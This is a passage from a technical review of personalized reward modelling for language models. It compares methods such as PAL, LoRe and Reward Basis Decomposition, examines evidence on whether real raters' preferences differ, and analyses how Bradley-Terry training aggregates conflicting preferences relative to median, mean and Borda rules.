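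Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allow negative weights and split them into two parts:

weights of rater i = population weights + deviation of rater i

If the population weight on formality is 0.2, two raters with deviations of +0.8 and −1.2 have weights of 1 and −1. Separate penalties keep the population part and the deviations from growing too large. Setting every deviation to zero gives everyone the same reward model, so the resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the deviations contribute.

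Eldagla and colleagues compared the methods on 60 simulated raters, whose likes and dislikes covered ten stylistic and other concepts. With one component, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, which is close to chance, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89%. With two components, LoRe also reached 89%. These results match the algebra, and they suggest that the simulated raters differed mostly along one line, so the test provides little evidence about how the methods perform with many dimensions.

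The two methods also weight raters differently. LoRe averages the loss within each rater before adding raters together, so someone with 500 comparisons has no more influence than someone with 50. Reward Basis Decomposition pools all comparisons, which gives the first person ten times the influence of the second. Pooling makes the basis more likely to include an unusual concern shared by the most active raters, and more likely to miss one that is common only among raters who make few comparisons.

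### Axes without rater identifiers

All of these methods require data showing which comparisons came from the same person. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Decomposed Reward Models, which find their axes without this information. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen response's embedding. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. An embedding of 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 directions, each of which can serve as a reward component. Luo and colleagues use the first 100.

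Principal component analysis does not distinguish a direction from its reverse, so Luo and colleagues note that both need considering. The raters' choices hardly affect the axes. The analysis depends on the average of z times its own transpose, where z is one of the differences. If the rater had chosen the other response, z would have changed sign but this product would have stayed the same. The choices matter only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts at the start. The axes therefore describe how the responses in the dataset vary, not what people disagree about. If the responses vary greatly in length and only slightly in religious tone, tone will rank low among the axes no matter how much raters care about it.

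The method first uses preferences when it chooses weights for a new user. It computes each component's logistic loss L on that user's comparisons and makes the component's weight proportional to e^−L. A component with a loss of 0.3 gets only about twice the weight of one with a loss of 1, so the weight stays spread across the components. Luo and colleagues tested this with five or 15 comparisons per user, but each "user" was a category of benchmark questions, such as humour or scientific rigour, rather than a person.

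Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, provide evidence that rater identifiers matter. Their model is linear with signed weights, like Reward Basis Decomposition but without the separate population term. They simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length and its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each new rater, the model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. When they instead fitted individual weights to features learned without rater identifiers, the result was no better than one reward for everyone. This shows that training on pooled comparisons can discard the information that distinguishes people, but it does not refute Luo and colleagues' method, because the experiment did not test principal components.

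### Placing a new rater

Once the shared part of a linear model is fixed, estimating a new rater's position is an ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns. This avoids the instability of fitting weights and components together. Chen and colleagues suggest using the average position of existing raters for someone who has not yet compared anything.

A few comparisons locate a person only roughly. For the rater at 0.2, ten comparisons between responses at 0 and 1 give an estimated position with a standard error of about 0.33. The 95% interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.85, so it includes 0.8, the position of a rater with the opposite taste. If the responses are at −1 and 2, which have the same midpoint, the standard error falls to 0.15. Responses that are further apart reveal more about the rater's position because the model multiplies the ideal point by the distance between them. The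 similarity that Zhang and colleagues found among language models' replies therefore also makes raters harder to locate.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) choose each new comparison by finding the pair of responses whose predicted outcome is most uncertain, given what the person's previous answers have revealed about their weights. In their experiments, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. With PAL, 20 comparisons from each new rater were enough to predict their preferences as accurately as those of existing raters, but this was an easy case because the raters in that dataset differed only in whether they preferred longer or shorter summaries.

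Chen and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why so few comparisons can be enough. In a version of PAL with a linear map, the error from placing a new rater with m comparisons shrinks in proportion to √(K/m), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of prototypes. This error does not depend on the size of the embedding, which is much larger than K. The full bound also includes a term for errors in the shared part of the model. That term is small only when the number of training raters is large compared with the square of the embedding's size, which is about 17 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The theorem therefore does not guarantee good results with a few thousand raters, though a model may do much better than this worst-case bound.

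Most of these methods also report a single position, even when there is little evidence for it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes existing methods for this, and for estimating each user's weights without using patterns in other users' preferences. Reward Basis Decomposition partly avoids the second problem, because its penalty pulls newcomers with few comparisons towards the population weights. Even so, when Eldagla and colleagues estimated weights for real newcomers from five comparisons each, accuracy was about 1.2 percentage points lower than when they gave everyone the population weights.

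### Which axes the data can identify

As with NOMINATE's map, an ideal-point model makes the same predictions if its raters and responses rotate together. Linear models have even more freedom. Suppose that one component measures formality and another measures length, and that a rater's weights are 1 and −0.5. Now replace the components with their sum and their difference, and the weights with 0.25 and 0.75. A response with a formality of 2 and a length of 1 gets a reward of 1.5 either way:

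1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5

For every response and every rater, applying any invertible matrix to the components and its inverse to the weights leaves the reward unchanged. The data can therefore identify each person's reward and the range of rewards that the basis can express, but not the individual components. Eldagla and colleagues point out that one could choose a matrix that makes a component appear to match a named concept as closely or as loosely as one liked, so they interpret only the combined rewards.

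Researchers can narrow the choice by adding conventions. Shenfeld and colleagues penalize large weights, which helps to fix the scale but still allows rotation, since rotating a list of weights does not change its length. Principal component analysis fixes the axes apart from their signs, but it does so by ranking them by variance. Banning negative weights still allows more than one set of prototypes. If all raters lie between 0.2 and 0.8, prototypes at 0 and 1 fit as well as prototypes at −1 and 2. The rater at 0.2 has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with the first pair and 0.6 and 0.4 with the second. Treating the prototypes as real types of people, or the weights as the share of each type in a person, would therefore be a mistake.

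In the example above, neither the sum nor the difference measures formality, but the model can represent any taste for formality by combining them. The lack of a component labeled "formality" is therefore not evidence that the dimension is missing. To check for an omitted dimension, an analyst should test whether some combination of the components reproduces the preference. The analyst must also align the axes of two separately trained models before comparing raters' weights between them.

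Sometimes the data don't identify every dimension of the space. Suppose every rater values length exactly half as much as formality. Their comparisons then reveal only one combination, formality plus half of length. The fitted model cannot represent a newcomer who wants formal but short responses, even though the original raters cared about both qualities.

Kang (2026) proves a formal version of this idea in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. The theorem's condition is that the raters' weights together span every direction of reward that could change which response is best for someone. When the condition holds, a simple learning algorithm's total regret (the reward it loses by choosing inferior responses) stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. When it fails, regret keeps growing at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class. The theorem applies to a fixed set of users,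 so a basis that satisfies the condition for today's raters may not satisfy it after new people join.

### What data the methods need

Halpern and colleagues noted that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. A second comparison helps a little. If half the raters are at 0.2 and half at 0.8, a person who compares the brief and detailed responses twice gives the same answer 54% of the time. If everyone is at 0.5, the figure is 50%. Detecting this difference reliably would require about 1,100 raters and a dataset that records which answers came from the same person. More comparisons per rater make the difference easier to detect.

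The problem also affects developers who want only a ranking for the whole population. Earlier work showed that one comparison per user may not identify the option with the highest average utility, even with unlimited users. Building on this, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of repeated comparisons needed in the worst case grows only logarithmically as the options become harder to separate.

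Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is tightest when every comparison comes from a different rater, because further answers from the same people give no information about other kinds of people. The bound concerns only how well the sample represents the population, so it does not show that one answer is enough to estimate someone's weights. A dataset needs many raters to cover the population and several comparisons from each to tell the raters apart.

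The table summarizes what each method requires. The last column gives typical numbers from the researchers' own tests, which do not guarantee an accurate position.

| Method | What describes a rater | Data for learning the shared part | Comparisons used to place a newcomer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | Non-negative weights on prototypes | Comparisons with rater identifiers | 10–20 |
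| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Non-negative weights on components | Comparisons with rater identifiers | 4–50 |
| Reward Basis Decomposition (Eldagla and colleagues) | Population weights plus a signed deviation | Comparisons with rater identifiers | 5–50 |
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | Signed weights on components | Comparisons with rater identifiers | 10–50 |
| Reward factorization (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Signed weights on components | Rater identifiers, and several raters judging the same pairs | 10–20 |
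| Decomposed Reward Models (Luo and colleagues) | Non-negative weights on principal components | Pooled comparisons without identifiers | 5–15 |

Shenfeld and colleagues need several people to judge the same pairs because their training starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair. Few datasets have this overlap. PRISM, which contains feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, originally had none, so the researchers used language models to simulate 50 judgments for each prompt.

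The other methods don't need overlap, because embeddings relate different responses to each other. But overlap is still useful. If each simulated rater saw only responses written to suit that rater, one shared component could learn to recognize the tailored response, and would predict everyone's choices without representing any difference between the raters. To prevent this, Eldagla and colleagues had all their simulated raters judge the same pool of responses.

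Finally, raters must be free to disagree. Many projects give raters a detailed rubric and keep only the raters whose judgments match the researchers'. Chen and colleagues argue that such data capture the rubric's criteria instead of the raters' preferences. No method of estimating positions can recover differences that the instructions have removed. In the training set of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of judgments about AI-generated images, 12,487 pairs had labels from different users, who disagreed about only 701 of them (5.6%).

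## How many dimensions do the preferences of AI raters have?

Researchers have listed about 20 reasons behind people's choices and used about 100 directions to analyse how AI responses differ, but these are dimensions of preference only if they separate people. To find out, researchers check whether knowing who the rater is makes a choice easier to predict. Knowing this helps a great deal with simulated raters who have different tastes. With real raters, the most careful test so far found no reliable benefit, and another experiment found a small one.

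### Counting reasons

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) analysed choices from Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which people compare the answers of two language models. They kept 18,319 choices from short English conversations. For each one, they told OpenAI's GPT-4o which response the person had chosen and asked it for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 different labels. GPT-4o merged similar labels into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. These 21 cover more than 89% of the labels.

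The study describes this as 89% of the "preference variation across individuals", but the figure measures coverage, not differences between people. If 100 people always chose the clearer response, clarity would explain every choice even though these people didn't differ at all. The most common categories are qualities that almost everyone values: clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). The analysis also doesn't track which choices came from the same person, so a taste for thoroughness and a taste for conciseness (15% of choices) could belong to different people, or to one person asking different kinds of question. The second is realistic because the mix of reasons changed with the topic. Humour and engagement mattered for questions about the arts but hardly at all for questions about programming.

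To check the labels, Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to explain choices that others had made. These 50 people selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time. The labels are therefore plausible explanations, but they may not be separate dimensions.

Named qualities can overlap heavily. Eldagla and colleagues located 11 concepts in a reward model's embeddings by having a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one concept at a time. They calculated that the 11 concepts had an effective number of dimensions, a measure similar to the one for party systems, of only about 3.5. Five concepts related to general quality had about 1.5, and "safety" and "values" pointed in almost exactly the same direction. A list of 21 categories may therefore correspond to far fewer directions in a reward model's embeddings.

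### Counting directions in the responses

In Decomposed Reward Models, "variation" means variance in the embedding differences between chosen and rejected responses. Luo and colleagues extracted components from 550,000 comparisons, some of them labelled by GPT models rather than people. Accuracy stopped improving at about 100 components.

Some of these components capture recognisable qualities. One picked the preferred response in 96% of test pairs about humour, compared with 69% for a single reward model. The researchers chose this component as the best of 100 after seeing the test scores, which inflates its score. But luck alone doesn't explain the score, since the best of 100 random guessers would have scored only about 64% on a category of this size.

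The method looks weaker when compared with random directions. After adapting to five examples from each category, the principal components raised average accuracy from 71% to 90%, while 100 random directions raised it to 85%. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from having many directions to choose from. With a larger base model, random directions accounted for about a third of the improvement.

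Even the benchmark categories that stood in for users in these tests did not need a separate dimension each. The weights for storytelling, humour and linguistic creativity had correlations of about 0.87 with one another. So the figure of 100 is the number of text directions that help to distinguish kinds of task, not an estimate of how many ways people disagree.

### Planted and real differences

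Chen and colleagues tested PAL on both artificial and real disagreements. For the artificial ones, they added colour filters to AI-generated images and simulated two groups of users who preferred different filters. When every pair contained filtered images, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward.

The real data came from workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts. With one prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal point, PAL predicted 59.3% of choices. With five prototypes it predicted 59.7%, and with ten, 59.5%. Ten prototypes allow raters to differ along as many as nine dimensions, but allowing for these differences barely improved the predictions.

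Bose and colleagues obtained larger gains on the same kind of data. They trained on 20 workers and tested on all 40. With 100 comparisons from each training worker, a single reward predicted 60.0% of choices, PAL 64.5% and LoRe 65.6%. With 150 comparisons, the single reward improved to 63.7%, while PAL fell to 64.1% and LoRe rose to 66.5%. PAL's advantage over the single reward shrank to 0.4 points, the same as in Chen and colleagues' own test. Part of the gap at 100 comparisons probably reflected how well each method works with a small training set, rather than differences between workers.

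### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two datasets offer a better chance of finding disagreement, because their creators recruited varied people and recorded who made each choice. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, PRISM, was created in 2023. Its 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts, many about their values or about controversial subjects. Each participant rated up to four responses from different models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and the participant then rated two of its responses at each turn. The responses came from 21 models, which were told to stay under 50 words.

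Zhang and colleagues collected a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 choices from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the choices were in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM. At the start of a conversation, each person chose from four responses. A language model wrote three of them together, with instructions to make them differ, and the fourth was its default answer.

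*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that PRISM records a rating for every response, while Community Alignment records only the favourite. Ratings contain more information, but people use scales differently. *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling raters with different habits produces a model of an average rater who doesn't exist. Comparing only one person's ratings of responses to the same prompt avoids most of this problem, since a generous rater and a strict one can still rank the responses in the same order.

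No two PRISM participants judged the same responses, so the dataset cannot show directly how often people disagree about a response. Community Alignment does show this for 2,582 of its prompts, because at least ten people judged the same responses to each. In Zhang and colleagues' separate survey of 15,000 people, most people's scores for values clustered around a balanced position. Substantial numbers were spread out in every direction, without forming separate camps.

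### A formatting bug in LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single reward. It did just as well for new raters as for the raters it had trained on, although each new rater supplied fewer than four examples on average. This is surprising, because even ten comparisons give only a rough estimate of a person's position.

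When Eldagla and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they found a bug in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected text, so a model could tell the two apart by punctuation. LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98% with the bug and fell to about 59% without it, which was no better than the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings.

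Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with LoRe's creators, report that the bug affected the published accuracies. The size of the effect is unclear, because 98% does not match the published 71% either. LoRe's figures for Reddit summaries may or may not have the same problem. The correction also matters for later work, because newer papers such as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* use LoRe as a baseline on PRISM.

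### One shared direction

Eldagla and colleagues used corrected data to test whether modeling real raters requires individual terms. With Reward Basis Decomposition, they could set every rater's deviation from the population weights to zero and measure how much accuracy fell.

They took 200 raters from Community Alignment, each with at least 50 usable pairs in English. The pretrained reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices, and the fitted model predicted about 67%. Removing all the individual terms changed the fitted model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was much the same with one component or 20. It also held when they removed the penalty on large deviations, which might have suppressed real differences, and when they included only the raters with the most data.

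A second test checked whether a reward direction fitted to one person predicts that person's choices better than a direction fitted to somebody else, as it should if raters differ. The average advantage was about zero on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

The three-point gain over the pretrained model came entirely from what the raters had in common. Eldagla and colleagues also divided 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves. The direction fitted to one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own direction. However, the direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 60% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the pretrained model did, so the direction is shared among people judging similar prompts and responses rather than among all raters.

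### How sensitive was the test?

Eldagla and colleagues planted individual differences to check that their method could detect them. They simulated 60 raters whose tastes conflicted so strongly that a single direction predicted only 52% of the choices, while a rater's own direction predicted 91%. They also altered the real PRISM embeddings to create two groups with opposite preferences along one direction. Held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per rater, so PRISM contains enough data per person to reveal a disagreement of this strength.

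But the planted disagreement was very strong. Even at the lowest strength above zero, the signal was half as long as a typical difference between two embeddings. If such a difference were spread evenly over an embedding's 4,096 coordinates, each would carry about 1/64 of its length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times as large as one coordinate's share. Real embeddings are not this even, but the comparison shows why the control provides little evidence about subtle tastes. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their results "do not rule out weaker or differently encoded individual preferences".

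The amount of data is a further limit. The Community Alignment raters had a median of 225 pairs each, but a choice among four responses yields three pairs, so that is only about 75 decisions, some of which were used for tuning and testing. Even among the simulated raters, the method matched only about half to their own planted direction.

Average accuracy can also hide the preferences of a minority. If one rater in 50 had an unusual taste, and modelling it improved accuracy for that person by five percentage points, average accuracy would rise by only 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from noise. The same problem arose in Congress, where farm votes followed their own pattern but were too few to affect the overall fit.

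The table compares the artificial and real results. For tests with several settings, it shows the results for the most diverse simulated population and the largest training set.

| Data | Differences between raters | One reward for everyone | With individual terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour-filtered images (Chen and colleagues) | Planted | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| Simulated users built from ten reward models (Bose and colleagues) | Planted | 86.4% | 93.8% |
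| Simulated users with likes and dislikes (Eldagla and colleagues) | Planted | 52% | 91% |
| Reddit summaries (Chen and colleagues) | Real | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| Reddit summaries (Bose and colleagues) | Real | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM, with the formatting bug (Bose and colleagues) | Real | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | Real | about 67% | about 67% |

### Asking the raters themselves

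Predicting old choices is an indirect way to test personalisation. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to talk to AI models without knowing which was which. Each participant compared four:

- an unmodified Llama model
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt
- a model trained on everyone's PRISM feedback
- a model trained on the same feedback, with a learned set of numbers for each participant

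The last model closely resembles a low-rank reward model, because it builds each participant's numbers as a weighted mixture of shared components.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the model with pooled training 4.3 points above the unmodified one, and the personalised model 5.8 points above it, so about three-quarters of the personalised model's improvement came from training on everyone's feedback. The remaining difference of about 1.5 points was statistically significant in the ratings, but not when participants ranked the models after talking to them. The model with a description in its prompt did worse than the unmodified one, largely because its answers were shorter.

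Length complicates the comparison, since both trained models wrote longer answers and participants tended to choose longer answers. After adjustment for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the unmodified one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. This suggests that the individual numbers captured real, if modest, differences in preference. Changing tastes probably do not explain the small gain, because 92% of participants agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences.

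Other 2026 studies are more favourable to personalisation, but their evidence is harder to apply to real disagreement. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), which describes its work as preliminary, reports that separate reward models for groups of workers fit those groups better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that general reward models do poorly on a benchmark of user-specific preferences, and that making them larger does not solve the problem. On questions about society and culture, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 75%, while a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 67%. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares many personalised reward models, but all three of its benchmarks use constructed users.

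Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. After reading the participant's conversations, it identified their favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones. Separating simulated users shows that a method can find differences of the kind it is designed to detect, but doesn't show whether real people differ in that way.

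### Why individual terms might add so little

The simplest explanation, that raters mostly agree, fits only some of the evidence. One half of the Community Alignment raters could stand in for the other, so those raters evidently agree on a good deal. But in Zhang and colleagues' survey, people chose very different responses when the options represented different values, which is hard to reconcile with general agreement. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators also agreed only moderately about the quality of personalised responses, and reward models trained on their ratings correlated with human judgments at only about 0.3.

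Some of this disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants' highest-rated model was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time, even though they rated and ranked the models in the same session. Across all pairs of models, ratings and rankings agreed roughly 79% of the time. This inconsistency limits how accurately any model of a person's tastes can predict their choices.

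People may also have steady preferences that no shared axis can predict, as American voters did about marijuana. Someone might want blunt medical advice but gentle relationship advice, and neither preference would help predict the other. A model that gives each rater fixed weights on a few components cannot represent this. *P-GenRM* (2026) addresses the problem by inferring a user's criteria anew for each situation. To distinguish such preferences from inconsistency, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions twice, as the survey of American voters did.

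Rating rules can remove disagreement before anyone analyses the data. Suppose that half of all applicants prefer brief summaries and half prefer detailed ones, and that the researchers prefer detail. If the researchers keep only applicants who agree with them at least 70% of the time, they will reject most of those who prefer brevity. The data will then show a single taste, no matter how many people they hire. Chen and colleagues point out that the researchers who collected the Reddit summary data used a strict rubric and kept only workers who agreed with them sufficiently. For ImageReward, a collection of judgments about AI-generated images, agreement with the researchers was a hiring criterion.

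The pattern is even more extreme in Pick-a-Pic, where users disagreed on none of the 2,714 comparable pairs in the validation and test sets. At the training set's 5.6% rate of disagreement, they should have disagreed on about 150. Chance cannot account for this, so some step in preparing the data probably removed the disagreements. Even a personalised model that had learned every user's taste perfectly would have had no advantage on these pairs.

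Rubrics convincingly explain PAL's result on summaries, but not the result on PRISM, whose participants judged answers to their own questions by their own standards. Community Alignment did train its participants, test their attention and check their written explanations. These steps were meant to encourage careful work rather than agreement, although the training may still have made people's standards more alike.

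For PRISM, a lack of variety in the responses is a more plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the participants' choices with those of an AI judge, which always favoured the response closer to a given value, such as tradition. They then fine-tuned language models on these choices. Models trained on PRISM's original responses expressed the value hardly more than before, winning close to half of comparisons with the same models before fine-tuning. The win rate rose to about 70% to 90% when the training used responses that a model had written to differ from each other. PRISM's responses therefore gave the models little to learn from, even when the preference for traditional values was perfectly consistent. The 50-word limit probably also hid differences in how long people like responses to be, and after the first turn both responses came from the same model.

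The Community Alignment dataset was designed to fix this, but individual terms added nothing there either. The choice of raters may partly explain this result, since Eldagla and colleagues used only English comparisons, which left out most of the dataset and much of the variation between countries. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in values within the United States alone.

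The embeddings may also fail to encode what divides people. Eldagla and colleagues took them from a model trained to give each response a single score. Such training rewards a model for representing what makes a response good on average, and does little to keep a religious tone distinct from other qualities. "Safety" and "values" are nearly identical in these embeddings, which also suggests that such distinctions are lost. The planted differences cannot test this explanation, because the researchers defined both the simulated tastes and the altered PRISM preferences as directions in the embeddings, which guaranteed that the embeddings encoded them.

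Two other results suggest that the choice of embeddings is not the only cause. Chen and colleagues used embeddings from a general-purpose text model for the Reddit summaries and still found almost no gain, although the rubric may explain that. Kirk and colleagues let training change the language model itself, and individual terms still added little. Neither study used Community Alignment, where the responses were more varied. Repeating Eldagla and colleagues' test on Community Alignment with all five countries, and with embeddings that can change during training, would show whether the differences between raters are small or were lost in the reward model's inputs.

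## Whose position wins when many raters are combined into one reward?

A developer who knew every rater's position exactly would still need a rule for combining them to decide what the AI model should write, because the positions don't determine how much each person's wishes should count when they conflict. Ordinary reward-model training already contains such a rule, although developers rarely choose it deliberately. It can favour a response that neither a majority vote nor an average would pick.

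To illustrate the difference, suppose five raters judge three responses on an axis from brief (0) to detailed (1). Response A is at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1. Three raters have an ideal point of 0 and two have an ideal point of 0.7, and for now everyone always chooses the nearer response. The three raters at 0 rank the responses A, B, C. The two at 0.7 are 0.2 from B, 0.3 from C and 0.7 from A, so they rank them B, C, A.

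### The median and the mean

On a single axis, majority choice follows the median rater, as Black's theorem implies. Suppose there is an odd number of raters, and the median rater prefers a response at x to one further right at y. The median rater is therefore to the left of the midpoint between x and y. Everyone further left is also on that side of the midpoint, so they all prefer x, and together with the median rater they make up more than half of the group. The same argument applies if x is to the right of y. A majority therefore agrees with the median rater about every pair of responses. In the example, the median rater is at 0, so A beats both B and C by three votes to two.

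Averaging gives a different answer. If each rater's reward is minus the squared distance, the average depends on

average of (x − a_i)² = (x − ā)² + variance of the ideal points

where a_i is rater i's ideal point and ā is the mean of all of them. The variance is the same for every response, so the response closest to the mean has the highest average reward. The mean here is 0.28, which is 0.22 from B and 0.28 from A, so B wins. The same formula works in any number of dimensions.

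The median does not depend on how far away the other raters are. If the two raters at 0.7 moved to 7, the median would stay at 0 but the mean would rise to 2.8. This makes the mean easier to manipulate. If the two raters at 0.7 answered as though they were at 1.75, they would move the mean to 0.7, their true position. Under the median rule, they could change the result only by pretending to be on the other side of the median, which would move it away from them.

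The mean has the advantage of counting how much people care, but its measure of this depends partly on the assumption that reward falls with squared distance. If reward fell with plain distance, A would have the higher average reward, because the raters are on average 0.28 from A and 0.38 from B. Both versions rank the responses identically for every rater, so the choices of someone who always picks the nearer response provide no evidence about which version is right.

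*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) defends the average reward as the target when one model has to serve everybody. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of one person's rewards leaves the data unchanged. But the constant can change the result of rules such as maximizing the worst-off person's reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice. Ordinary training, however, doesn't compute this average.

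### Bradley–Terry training and the Borda score

The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If the Bradley–Terry model can give each response any score and has enough comparisons, it ranks responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later applied the result to RLHF.

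The proof is short. Write σ for the logistic function, and suppose that every pair is compared equally often. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one score r(y) makes no difference, which requires

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y preferred to z)

where z runs over the other responses. The right-hand side is the Borda score multiplied by the number of alternatives. Now count each response's comparison with itself as a tie, which adds one half to both sides. The left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

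The table applies this to the example.

| Response | Average squared distance | Borda score | Borda score without C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.196 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.166 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.636 | 0.2 | – |

B has the highest Borda score because all five raters prefer it to C. The fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that raters choose A over B 42% of the time, although 60% of them prefer A. If the developer removes C, A takes the lead, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B. Training the language model magnifies the switch. With β = 10 and a language model that initially produced all the responses equally often, the trained model writes B about 95% of the time if the comparisons included C, and A about 98% of the time if they didn't.

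*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-person example with the same pattern of rankings to argue that RLHF fails to respect the majority. That description is fair, but whether the failure is a fault depends on the aim, since B also has the higher average reward here. The dependence on C is harder to defend, because removing C changes neither the majority's choice between A and B nor the average reward of either.

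Small changes in the data can have the same effect. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user give one response an average reward of 4.5 and another an average of 5. Raising a third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% moves the first response ahead of the second. More data of the same kind would not correct this order.

Adding near-copies of a response can also change which response wins. If the developer adds three near-copies of A to the example with all three responses, and raters are evenly split between the copies, A's Borda score becomes 0.54 and B's 0.52, so A leads again. This is a realistic risk because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that weights each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than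 to any other response, so crowded responses count for less. The correction is only as good as the measure of distance, and it doesn't remove the effect of a distinct third option such as C.

### How noise and the shape of the reward change the result

These calculations assume that raters always choose the nearer response. If they instead choose with the logistic probabilities that PAL uses, only 49.3% of choices between A and B go to A. B then has the higher score with or without C. The logistic function is almost linear near zero, so when rewards differ only slightly, the share of choices is roughly determined by the average difference in reward. Raters with only a slight preference choose each response about half the time, so they have little effect on the total. As raters choose more reliably, the share of choices that go to A approaches the share of raters who prefer A.

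The option with the highest Borda score can also be a compromise with a lower average reward than the alternatives, which Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". In their example, three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths. The first type gives rewards of 0, 1 and 4 to short, medium and long summaries, the second gives 4, 1 and 0, and the third gives 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But the medium summary wins about 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so it has the highest Borda score.

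An ideal-point model with squared distances cannot represent this population. Its average reward has a single peak at the raters' mean ideal point, so a medium summary can never score below both a short and a long one. Using the model therefore means assuming that compromises are reasonably good. This is plausible for length, but less so when people want incompatible things, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone grieving.

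### A linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that each response can have its own score. Real reward models calculate scores from shared parameters, so they can violate the basic requirement that a response everyone prefers to another should score higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models trained with any of a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

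In an example that uses their construction, a linear reward has two components, detail and warmth. Response P scores 2 on detail and 1 on warmth, Q scores 1 and 1, and R scores 0 and 0. For 60% of raters, the reward is detail plus warmth, so they rank the responses P, Q, R. The other 40% only want less detail, so they rank them R, Q, P. Every pair splits 60–40 in favour of the more detailed response, and the best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. A weight of 0.27 on detail and zero on warmth produces exactly these rewards.

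Each response now gets a near-copy. S, the copy of R, is less detailed by 0.001 and warmer by 0.002. Everyone prefers S to R, the majority because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the minority because they like less detail. But the copies barely change the fitted weights, so S gets a lower reward than R.

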